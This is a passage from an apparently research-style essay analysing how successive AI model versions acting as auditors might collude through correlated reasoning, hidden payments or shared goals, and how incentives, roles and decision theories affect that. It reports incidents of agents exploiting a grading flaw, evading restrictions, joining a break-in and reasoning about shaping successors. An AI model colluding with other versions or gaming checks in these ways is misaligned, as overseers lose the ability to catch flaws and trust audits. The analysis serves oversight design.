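|---|---|---|
| **Amplification** | Copies of one model answer different subquestions | The next model learns to match the team's answers, and no copy earns anything by exposing another |
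| **Recursive reward modelling** | Older models help evaluate a newer one | Helpers earn rewards for useful evaluations, as judged by humans or other models |
| **Debate** | Two models argue in nearly identical roles | One wins exactly when the other loses |

Recursive reward modelling is the scheme most similar to the audit chain. Its protection depends on whether the newer model can affect how well its evaluator does. Amplification gives copies different work but doesn't set them against one another, so it isn't designed to prevent collusion.

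*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two models. Both see a question and give an answer, then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each model tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, Irving and colleagues expect both models to be truthful in every Nash equilibrium.

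According to *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), the original debate paper mentions that the game is zero-sum but doesn't formalise or analyse this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalises it by setting the first player's payoff to the probability that the judge accepts its side, and the second player's to 1 minus that probability. The payoffs always add up to 1, so a deal can only move winning chances from one player to the other.

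Finnveden's condition for a deal gives the same result. If one debater gives up *x* of its chance of winning and the other gives up *y* in return, their benefit-to-cost ratios are *y*/*x* and *x*/*y*, which multiply to 1. Neither correlation gap can be greater than 1, so the product of the ratios and the gaps can't be either, and no deal benefits both debaters, even if they are perfect copies. Debate's protection therefore comes from its payoffs rather than its roles, since the two roles are almost the same and developers can train a single model to play both.

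### When debaters are copies

Removing the gain from collusion doesn't guarantee that copies will compete. Suppose that an honest debater beats a liar 80% of the time, and that each debater has a 50% chance of winning when both are honest or both lie. If the opponent's choice is held fixed, honesty adds 30 percentage points to a debater's chance of winning, whether the opponent is honest or not.

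An evidential reasoner sees a smaller advantage in honesty. If the opponent makes the same choice 90% of the time, honesty wins 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 53% of the time and lying wins 47%, so the advantage falls from 30 percentage points to 6. With a perfect copy it disappears, because each debater wins half the time whether both are honest or both lie.

A small shared interest outside the debate could then make both debaters lie. Suppose both want the judge to accept a particular false answer, perhaps because it would spare them retraining, and the judge accepts it if both lie. With a 90% match, evidential debaters would lie if they valued this outcome at more than about 7% of a win. A causal reasoner would lie only if it valued the outcome at more than 30% of a win, even if it were certain its opponent would lie.

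Christiano is optimistic partly because of games in which the players have nearly opposed goals, but he notes that the opposition is never perfect, because both players may be able to do well by changing the setup. Some people who find Drexler's case persuasive for large, varied groups still expect two sufficiently capable debaters to collude.

Other designs give up the zero-sum payoffs. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes competitive debaters that faked evidence, made overconfident claims or repeated each other, and proposes that debaters share the goal of giving the judge missing information. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), one model talks to the user and another gives it feedback, and training rewards both when the first answers safely without refusing too often.

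*The Alignment Waltz* gives its models different roles and a shared payoff, while debate gives its models similar roles and opposed payoffs. A shared reward gives the models a reason to cooperate openly, and if the reward has a flaw, both benefit from exploiting it. This suggests that unequal roles don't prevent collusion, since if they did, the feedback model would be a safer check than an opposing debater. The design may still produce better answers when the reward is accurate.

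### Contests at every level

Nested oversight can also put each model in a contest with its overseer, as in Engels and colleagues' games between a Guard and a Houdini. Their best estimated success rate was 51.7%, for debate, which is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

Their formula shows why a designer might want many levels. The probability that a Guard wins depends on its Elo rating minus the Houdini's. It is 50% when the ratings are equal and 91% when the Guard is 400 points ahead. Suppose that each point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role, and that the final system is 1,000 points above the first Guard in general ability, but its Houdini rating is only 300 points above that Guard's rating. If the first Guard checks the final system directly, it succeeds 15% of the time. With six equal steps, each Guard has a 96% chance of winning,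 and the whole process succeeds 76% of the time.

These calculations assume that every Guard is trying to win. Suppose instead that each of the five Guards after the first has a 10% chance of deliberately letting its successor through. If they decide independently, the overall success rate falls from 76% to 45%. If they all make the same choice, it falls only to 69%, because 90% of the time none of them colludes. But in the other 10% of cases all five collude, so none is left to catch the problem.

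Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real oversight steps may depend on one another in ways their model omits. Their Guards and Houdinis had unequal roles in every game, but the researchers also prompted them to pursue opposing aims. The results therefore measure how well Guards can oversee stronger systems, not whether the role itself makes a model willing to do so.

### Changing how models decide

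The "narrow" decision theories from the discussion of Drexler's proposal would address superrational collusion more directly. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory" that meets five requirements, each of which would block one of the routes to leniency in an audit chain.

| What the model would do | What this would prevent |
|---|---|
| **Always defect against copies of itself** | Leniency between similar versions that audit each other |
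| **Try to cheat on deals with distant agents, and never bind itself** | Leniency based on an earlier commitment |
| **Always think it knows who it is** | Leniency from doubt about its position |
| **Refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging** | Updateless leniency by version 1 |
| **Never turn itself into another kind of agent, or create one** | Loss of the other four traits |

Causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth requirements, and perhaps the third. It fails the last because a causal reasoner would change itself if it could, since it can see that other kinds of agent do better in many situations. A developer could restrict a model's ability to modify itself, but a model that helps train its successor might pass on a different decision theory.

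Known roles can still be necessary when versions reason causally. Xu and Hubinger describe a prisoner's dilemma with a 50% chance that the players' actions are swapped before the game assigns payoffs. Suppose two versions audit each other with the running example's payoffs, and the system has the same 50% chance of crediting each with the other's choice. If only one is lenient, each expects the average of −2 and 5, which is 1.5. If the other version is lenient, a version expects 3 from leniency and 1.5 from reporting. If the other reports, it expects 1.5 from leniency and 0 from reporting. Leniency is therefore the dominant choice, even for a causal reasoner that ignores all correlation. Designers who want causal reasoners to report need to make sure that each one knows whose payoff its choice will affect.

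Myopia, meaning caring only about the immediate reward, isn't sufficient either. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could myopically pursue almost any goal, including not pressing the button in their example. A myopic auditor might want to pass its successor now.

### An auditor that ignores its influence

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a stricter form of causal reasoning called "lonely CDT" (LCDT). An ordinary causal reasoner ignores correlation but still considers how its actions will influence other agents. An LCDT agent ignores that influence too. When it makes a decision, it cuts the last link on every path in its causal diagram of the world that leads from its current choice to another agent's choice or to one of its own future choices. It then decides as if nothing it does now could affect those choices.

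The aim is to prevent deception, since an agent that thinks it can't influence anyone has no reason to mislead them. It would also have no reason to be lenient in the hope that another version will be lenient in return.

But LCDT can also remove the reason to report. In the running example, leniency loses the auditor 2 points because humans might catch and penalise it. An LCDT auditor would think its leniency couldn't affect the humans' decision to penalise it, so the loss would fall from 2 to 0, leaving it indifferent between leniency and reporting. The post that introduces LCDT acknowledges that, more generally, such an agent sees no point in giving a human the right answer, or even in asking someone to open a door. One commenter suggested that it would do better with a reward from a sensor or software that it didn't regard as an agent. An automatic penalty might therefore preserve the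 auditor's incentive to report.

The post also acknowledges that an LCDT agent must know which parts of the world are agents. If it models a person as a collection of mechanical parts, it may be willing to deceive her. Commenters raised two other problems:

- An LCDT agent can't try to change which button someone presses, but it can rewire the buttons so that they have different effects.
- Its predictions can become incoherent. If it burns someone's kite, it may still expect her to go on flying it.

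The post's main answer is to have LCDT agents simulate other reasoners, such as a person who can consult simulated people, instead of acting in the world. That might be useful for other purposes, but an auditor has to influence the humans who read its reports.

Christiano was more hopeful about controlling decision theories in general. Designers choose what training selects for, so he thought they could favour decision theories that are easier to analyse, and train directly against collusion where they expect it. Kundu and colleagues' experiment suggests that models already vary, since GPT 5.4 mini defected against supposedly identical players while six other models cooperated. But it doesn't show how to deliberately produce a model that defects in this way, or whether its successor would do the same.

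### Supervisors who protect the people they supervise

Economists have studied a similar problem in human organisations. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed a three-level hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. The roles are unequal, and everyone knows them. His examples include foremen and workers, auditors and firms, and PhD advisers and their students.

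In one case, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the parts arrive, so he hires an engineer to inspect a sample and report the number of faults. If the principal can observe every payment, he can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the report.

But if the engineer and the worker can make hidden payments to each other, they can choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split the money. They will always understate the faults, so the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal has no reason to hire an engineer. Tirole calls this an extreme case. An engineer may still be useful if the principal can observe something else about the quality of the work.

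In the running example, if covering up a fault lowers the engineer's payoff by 2 and raises the worker's by 5, any hidden payment between 2 and 5 from the worker to the engineer makes the cover-up benefit both. Without such a payment, the engineer reports the fault, just as version 1 does. The two cases have the same hierarchy and differ only in whether the worker can repay the engineer.

Tirole expected hidden rewards in real organisations to be mostly non-monetary, and those between AI models would most likely be non-monetary too. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly as evidence that supervisors protect the people below them. Managers there had great difficulty getting information from foremen, who usually sided with their workers.

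### Paying auditors to report

One way to deter collusion is to reward auditors for reporting flaws. Suppose two model versions audit each other and earn an extra 3 points for each genuine flaw they report. A lenient auditor now loses 5 points, the 2 it already lost plus the missed reward. The other version gains 5 points from that leniency, so even perfectly correlated versions gain nothing from mutual leniency. With a slightly higher reward, they strictly prefer to report. The same reward would make a hidden payment for leniency ineffective, because the audited version wouldn't pay more than the 5 points it gains.

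The reward might also tempt auditors to invent flaws, so humans need some way to verify reports. Tirole describes another solution for a case where the principal can measure the final outcome in money and the supervisor doesn't mind risk. The supervisor pays the principal a fixed amount and takes on all the gains and losses, and so loses money from any harmful cover-up. For a model, this might mean basing the auditor's score on how the audited version performs later, if humans can reliably observe its failures.

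An auditor may also collude by not looking for flaws. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to let the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. In the extended model, the principal can ignore this possibility when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. The auditor in the running example has already found the flaw, but a real auditor could avoid finding one, and humans might have trouble distinguishing that from an honest failure.

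Adding more levels of supervision may not help much. In a student term paper that extends Tirole's model, Xiong finds that adding another supervisor alongside the first is always worthwhile. Adding someone to supervise the supervisor can also be worthwhile, but adding levels beyond that never is. This result favours several auditors for each model over a long chain, though the advantage would shrink if the auditors were copies with the same reasons to be lenient.

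### Replacing the auditor

Tirole argues that long relationships help supervisors and agents enforce their private deals. He thinks this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and why governments move civil servants between posts. A newcomer hasn't promised the agent anything and may not stay long enough to collect a favour in return.

Replacing one copy of a model with another would disrupt private deals but not superrational leniency, because the new copy can reach the same conclusion as the old one without knowing about its predecessor's arrangements. Replacing it with a model that reasons differently might help, but only by making the versions less alike. Blocking favours to auditors works against both kinds of collusion, because a self-interested auditor is lenient only if it expects something in return, whether through a private deal or because other versions reason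 as it does.

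## How alike do real model versions decide, and do roles change it?

Replacing an auditor with another model prevents superrational leniency only if the two models decide differently. The examples so far have assumed a correlation gap, but for real models we have to estimate it, and people can disagree about what it means.

### What does it mean for two programs' choices to correlate?

The simplest measure is how often two models make the same choice, but it can mislead. Suppose two versions are each lenient in 70% of audits, independently of each other. They agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, yet the gap is zero, because one version's choice is no evidence about the other's. If both versions always report, they agree 100% of the time, but we can't tell from their record what either would do if the other were lenient.

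The gap also depends on who is estimating it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can make different choices. Suppose each copy is lenient with the same probability *p* and chooses independently. A researcher who has run the model thousands of times knows that *p* is 0.7. One copy's choice tells her nothing more about the other's, so for her the gap is zero.

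A copy that doesn't know *p*, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, should treat its own choice as evidence about *p*. It should put the chance that the other copy is lenient at 2/3 if it is lenient itself, and at 1/3 if it reports. Its gap is therefore 1/3, and it disagrees with the researcher even though neither has made a mistake. A gap of 1/3 is less than the 0.4 needed for leniency in the running example, but a copy that thought *p* was probably close to either 0 or 1 would have a larger gap.

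Turning off the randomness creates a different problem. Suppose two researchers disagree about what version 3's choice indicates about version 2's. One thinks version 2 is 90% likely to be lenient if version 3 is, and 30% likely otherwise. The other puts these chances at 70% and 60%. If version 3 is lenient, they can check what version 2 did. But version 3 always gives the same output for the same input, so it never reports in this case, and the researchers can't test the 30% against the 60%. The gap between the two chances is 0.6 for the first researcher and 0.1 for the second, and these gaps would lead version 3 to opposite decisions.

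The researchers can still compare the methods behind their estimates by using each to predict the outputs of other programs, where the answers are easy to look up. The method with the better record deserves more trust, assuming that success in those cases carries over to the audit. But a good enough method may predict version 2's choice outright. Version 3's own choice would then add no evidence, and the gap would disappear.

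### Cooperation based on a similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), two players each choose a program, called a *policy*, to play a game for them. The policies don't have to estimate their similarity, because each receives a single number before acting that indicates how different the two are. This is far less information than the full code that Tennenholtz's programs read.

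In one of their examples, a policy that cooperates gives the other player 3, and a policy that defects gives its own player 1. Each policy has a threshold, and cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus some noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3. Now suppose that one player lowers her threshold to 0.9:

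1. The distance between the thresholds becomes 0.1, so each policy sees 0.1 plus its noise.
2. Her policy cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8. It defects 20% of the time, which gains her 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
3. The other policy cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.9. It defects 10% of the time, which loses her 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.
4. Her payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so she should have kept the threshold of 1.

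A causal decision theorist would accept this argument because a player who changes her policy also changes the number that the other policy receives. The versions in the audit chain don't influence one another this way. The scheme is therefore closer to program equilibrium than to superrationality, although players benefit from being alike in both.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, such policies can support the same outcomes of a two-player game as programs that read each other's code. These are the outcomes that give each player at least what she could guarantee herself. The theorem covers asymmetric games, and mutual leniency in the unequal audit is one of these outcomes, so unequal stakes don't prevent this kind of collusion. Leniency towards a version that can't repay its auditor is still not one of them.

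In an asymmetric game, however, the measure may have little to do with how alike the players are. The proof uses one that equals 0 if both players submitted the policies intended for their positions and 1 otherwise, so it shows whether they are following a plan.

A second theorem applies only to symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players. If the measure meets some conditions, such as being lowest for copies, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. Players in unequal positions can't rely on this, since a copied policy may be worth much less to the player who copies it. They still have to choose between several possible deals.

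Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks in this setting. Networks that started with random parameters and took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies and defect against randomly generated policies, the networks still cooperated some of the time after this best-response training.

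### How models respond to a similarity score

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most recent language models defect in one-shot social dilemmas if they know nothing about the other player, whether or not the models reason before answering. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that the six models averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation), and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. Hidden deals of the kind Tirole described may therefore be a more immediate danger than silent cooperation between models that know nothing about each other.

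Most models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment cooperated with a supposedly identical player, and the experiment also tested how similar the other player had to be. In the standard version, a model that cooperated lost 1 point and the other player gained 2, so an evidential reasoner would need a correlation gap above 0.5 to cooperate. The six models that responded most regularly switched to full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit from 2 points to 5, the required gap fell to 0.2. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then cooperated almost every time above thresholds between 10% and 30%. These models weighed similarity against the stakes, much as the theory predicts.

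Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. In one response at 100%, it reasoned that both players would recognise defection as the dominant choice and therefore defect. This is Hofstadter's argument with the opposite conclusion. Two players who are certain to reason alike can be sure that their choices will match, but that doesn't determine whether they will cooperate or defect.

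The models' choices also depended on wording. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage *difference*, Haiku defected at every level, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. Emphasising the differences between version 3 and version 4 might therefore make some models less lenient, even if their incentives stay the same. Gemini hardly responded to the rewording, so a designer couldn't rely on this effect.

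Models also responded to poor evidence of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told them some similarity scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally ignored these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score was 100%.

In another test, the models estimated their similarity from each other's answers and reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They then played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 1 point if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated. They averaged 1.62 points. When the similarity score instead reflected how often their answers actually agreed, they averaged 1.02. An auditor might likewise be lenient because it overestimates how closely its predecessor's reasoning resembles its own. It would lose 2 points, but the flaw would still get through.

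### How much do successive versions differ?

Affonso also found that the cooperation rates of some model families changed greatly from one generation to the next.

| Models, from older to newer | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini** | 50%, 39%, 6% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash** | 8%, 29%, 57% |
| **Claude Sonnet and Opus, versions 4.5 and 4.6** | All between 69% and 72% |

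The OpenAI and Google models moved in opposite directions, while Anthropic's larger models barely changed. So closely related models don't necessarily decide alike, and a result for one version may not hold for its successor. All of these models now have successors.

Matching averages don't establish a correlation gap either, as the example of two versions that were independently lenient 70% of the time shows. Repeated games make the gap especially hard to measure because players can react to each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% of rounds after its opponent had defected. Two such players may make the same choice only because each is responding to the other's last move. An auditor in the running example can't respond this way because it doesn't see its predecessor's choice before making its own.

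In 2024, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a decision theory test made up of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. According to Kundu and colleagues, more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory on this test, and Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues, later versions will be more likely to treat their own choices as evidence about what other versions will choose.

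The scores are only a rough guide. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives the example of a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that the program will learn to act more in line with causal than evidential decision theory. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counted as the causal answer, but a committed evidential theorist could also say no.

Cooper set aside questions of this kind and looked at the 17 others on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. In 13 of them, updateless and evidential reasoning would give the same answer. Only two clearly distinguished updateless from evidential reasoning, the difference that determines whether version 1 reports. The questions also test what a model says about a dilemma, which may differ from what it does in a real audit.

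### Copies that know they are copies

If superrationality strongly influenced models, they should cooperate more once they learn that they are playing against themselves. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this in a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the players. Some prompts described the opponent as "another AI agent", and others called it by the model's own name.

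In the first two experiments, the opponent's name was false, because GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 played Qwen3. The prompts closest to the running example told both players to maximise their own points. With these prompts, seeing its own name as the opponent's raised GPT-4o's average contribution by about 3 points in the first experiment and Sonnet 4's by 3.3. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name and no longer asked for reasoning, the increases shrank to 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Sonnet 4.

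The third experiment used four real copies of each model. With the self-interested prompt, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing copies, Llama 4 contributed less, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference. Players could also reward and punish one another over the rounds, so even Qwen3's increases may not be superrational.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) reported much steadier results in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. Their agents planned ahead in simple social dilemmas and consistently settled into cooperation. In their explanation, an agent works out whether its partner behaves as it does, then treats its own deliberation as evidence of what the partner will decide. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents could infer their similarity from past interactions, which models in an ordinary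 one-shot game can't do. Access to records of earlier audits might let a version do the same.

### Generosity without anything in return

Version 1 can help its successor but gets nothing back. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) put three recent models in a similar position. Each model was one of many instances that earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits per round to keep running. An instance whose balance fell below zero shut down permanently. The model under test chose how many credits it and another instance would earn, and in the basic setting the other instance never learned about the choice.

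Perrault and Wilder varied how they described the other instance. GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for its own "continuation", a "fork" of itself or a model with similar goals as highly as credits for itself. Claude Fable 5.1 did so for nearly every kind of counterpart, and it accepted shutdown so that the counterpart could keep running. GLM 5.3 showed some concern for every counterpart.

This is a reason for caution about relying on known positions. The unravelling starts because version 1 cares only about its own payoff, but these models often acted as if they cared about someone else's. It is unclear, though, whether this generosity, or Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the final round of Affonso's games, would carry over to an audit.

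Perrault and Wilder also tested a setting more likely to elicit superrational reasoning. They told the models that the evaluation would run many times under different conditions, and that success meant a high average number of credits for the model. Copies could therefore raise the average by helping one another. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 instead became more selfish. Only Fable began to value credits for its continuation or fork more than credits for other models, which fits cooperation among copies.

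Changing a single word also had a large effect. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to earn an extra 10,000 credits for its "continuation" but almost never did so for a "fork", even though the prompts described both in identical language as duplicates of the model's whole context. Both were equally similar to the model, so the difference must have come from what the labels suggested. Labels in an audit might have similar effects, but Perrault and Wilder doubt that current models have stable dispositions in this area and expect different framings to change the results.

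### When copies make different choices

Copies can also diverge once they have had different experiences. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on 71 mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat. After one agent found a flaw in the automatic grading, the exploit spread among them, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

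Nine agents exploited the flaw readily, and five did so after hesitating. Another 24 refused, and many of them reported the problem or protested to the other agents. The remaining 62 never noticed it. Two agents picked at random from the 38 that knew of the flaw would have about a 52% chance of having made the same choice, whether to exploit it or to refuse.

Sharing a model therefore didn't make the agents' decisions match. They had received different messages at different times, and some had their own reason to complain because they had lost credit for honest work to cheats. Versions in an audit chain would also have different histories, and by default nobody would know how much that weakened the correlation between their decisions.

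### Behaviour that resembles superrational collusion

Several recent findings may look like collusion between versions but have other explanations. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. An auditor with this bias might approve its successor's work because it resembles its own. It would do so whatever it expected other versions to do, so knowing its position wouldn't prevent the approval. But Epoch AI compared models' output with human work, not with their successors' output, and overrating a piece of work is different from finding a flaw and hiding it.

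In other cases, the agents communicated. Clark describes AI agents that left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki during a task in which they were only supposed to read the internet. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. In the separate message-board incident that METR investigated, about 700 of the agents involved also joined a break-in at another company. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

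These incidents leave little doubt that agents from one developer will sometimes work together against its wishes if they find a way to communicate. The incidents are weak evidence about agents that can't communicate, because an agent that can read the others' messages doesn't have to infer their plans from its own. Perrault and Wilder add that some agents in the break-in appeared to sacrifice their own chances for the group, and that the public evidence can't establish why. The agents might have cared about the group's success or shared its goals. Their similarity might also have mattered only because it helped them guess where the others would leave messages.

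In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. This reasoning is causal, because what a model does in training affects what it becomes. A version that reasons this way doesn't need a partner whose decisions correlate with its own, so known positions wouldn't stop it from trying to shape its successors. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so it wasn't colluding against them, but Apollo Research warns that a model could preserve bad goals in the same way.

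### Testing the effect of roles

None of the experiments described here gives models numbered places in an oversight hierarchy and compares their leniency with and without that knowledge, but a few come close. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models with similar internal representations cooperate more with each other. In one of its four games, which the researchers ran with 529 ordered pairs of models, the roles were unequal: one player gave a one-word hint and the other guessed a secret word. But both players had the same goal, a correct guess, so the game tested how well they understood each other and didn't require either to give anything up. The agents labeled "Leader" and "Follower" in Yuan and colleagues' ball-collecting experiment also shared a goal.

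A direct test could use the running example's payoffs and make three changes, one at a time. The theory predicts the following for an auditor that starts out lenient:

| Reason for leniency | Tell it that humans audit it | Hide which model it is auditing | Cut the benefit of leniency from 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlated reasoning** | Reports | Little change | Reports |
| **Updateless policy** | Still lenient | Little change | Reports |
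| **Same goals as its successor** | Still lenient | Reports, unless it can guess | Reports |
| **Bias towards its own kind of work** | Still lenient | Still lenient | Still lenient |

Only the first kind of leniency should disappear when the auditor is told that it is at the top. Each change might have side effects. For example, telling a model that humans audit it could also make it more careful to avoid getting caught. Researchers could check for this by telling some auditors that an unrelated model audits them, which also removes the correlation.

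They would also have to judge the auditors mainly by their actions. Perrault and Wilder found that some of GPT Sol 5.6's changes in behaviour were almost entirely absent from the summaries of its reasoning. They could read GLM 5.3's full reasoning, and in 19% of its responses in the basic setting, it mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation. A model that suspects it is being tested may report a flaw that it would otherwise have let pass.
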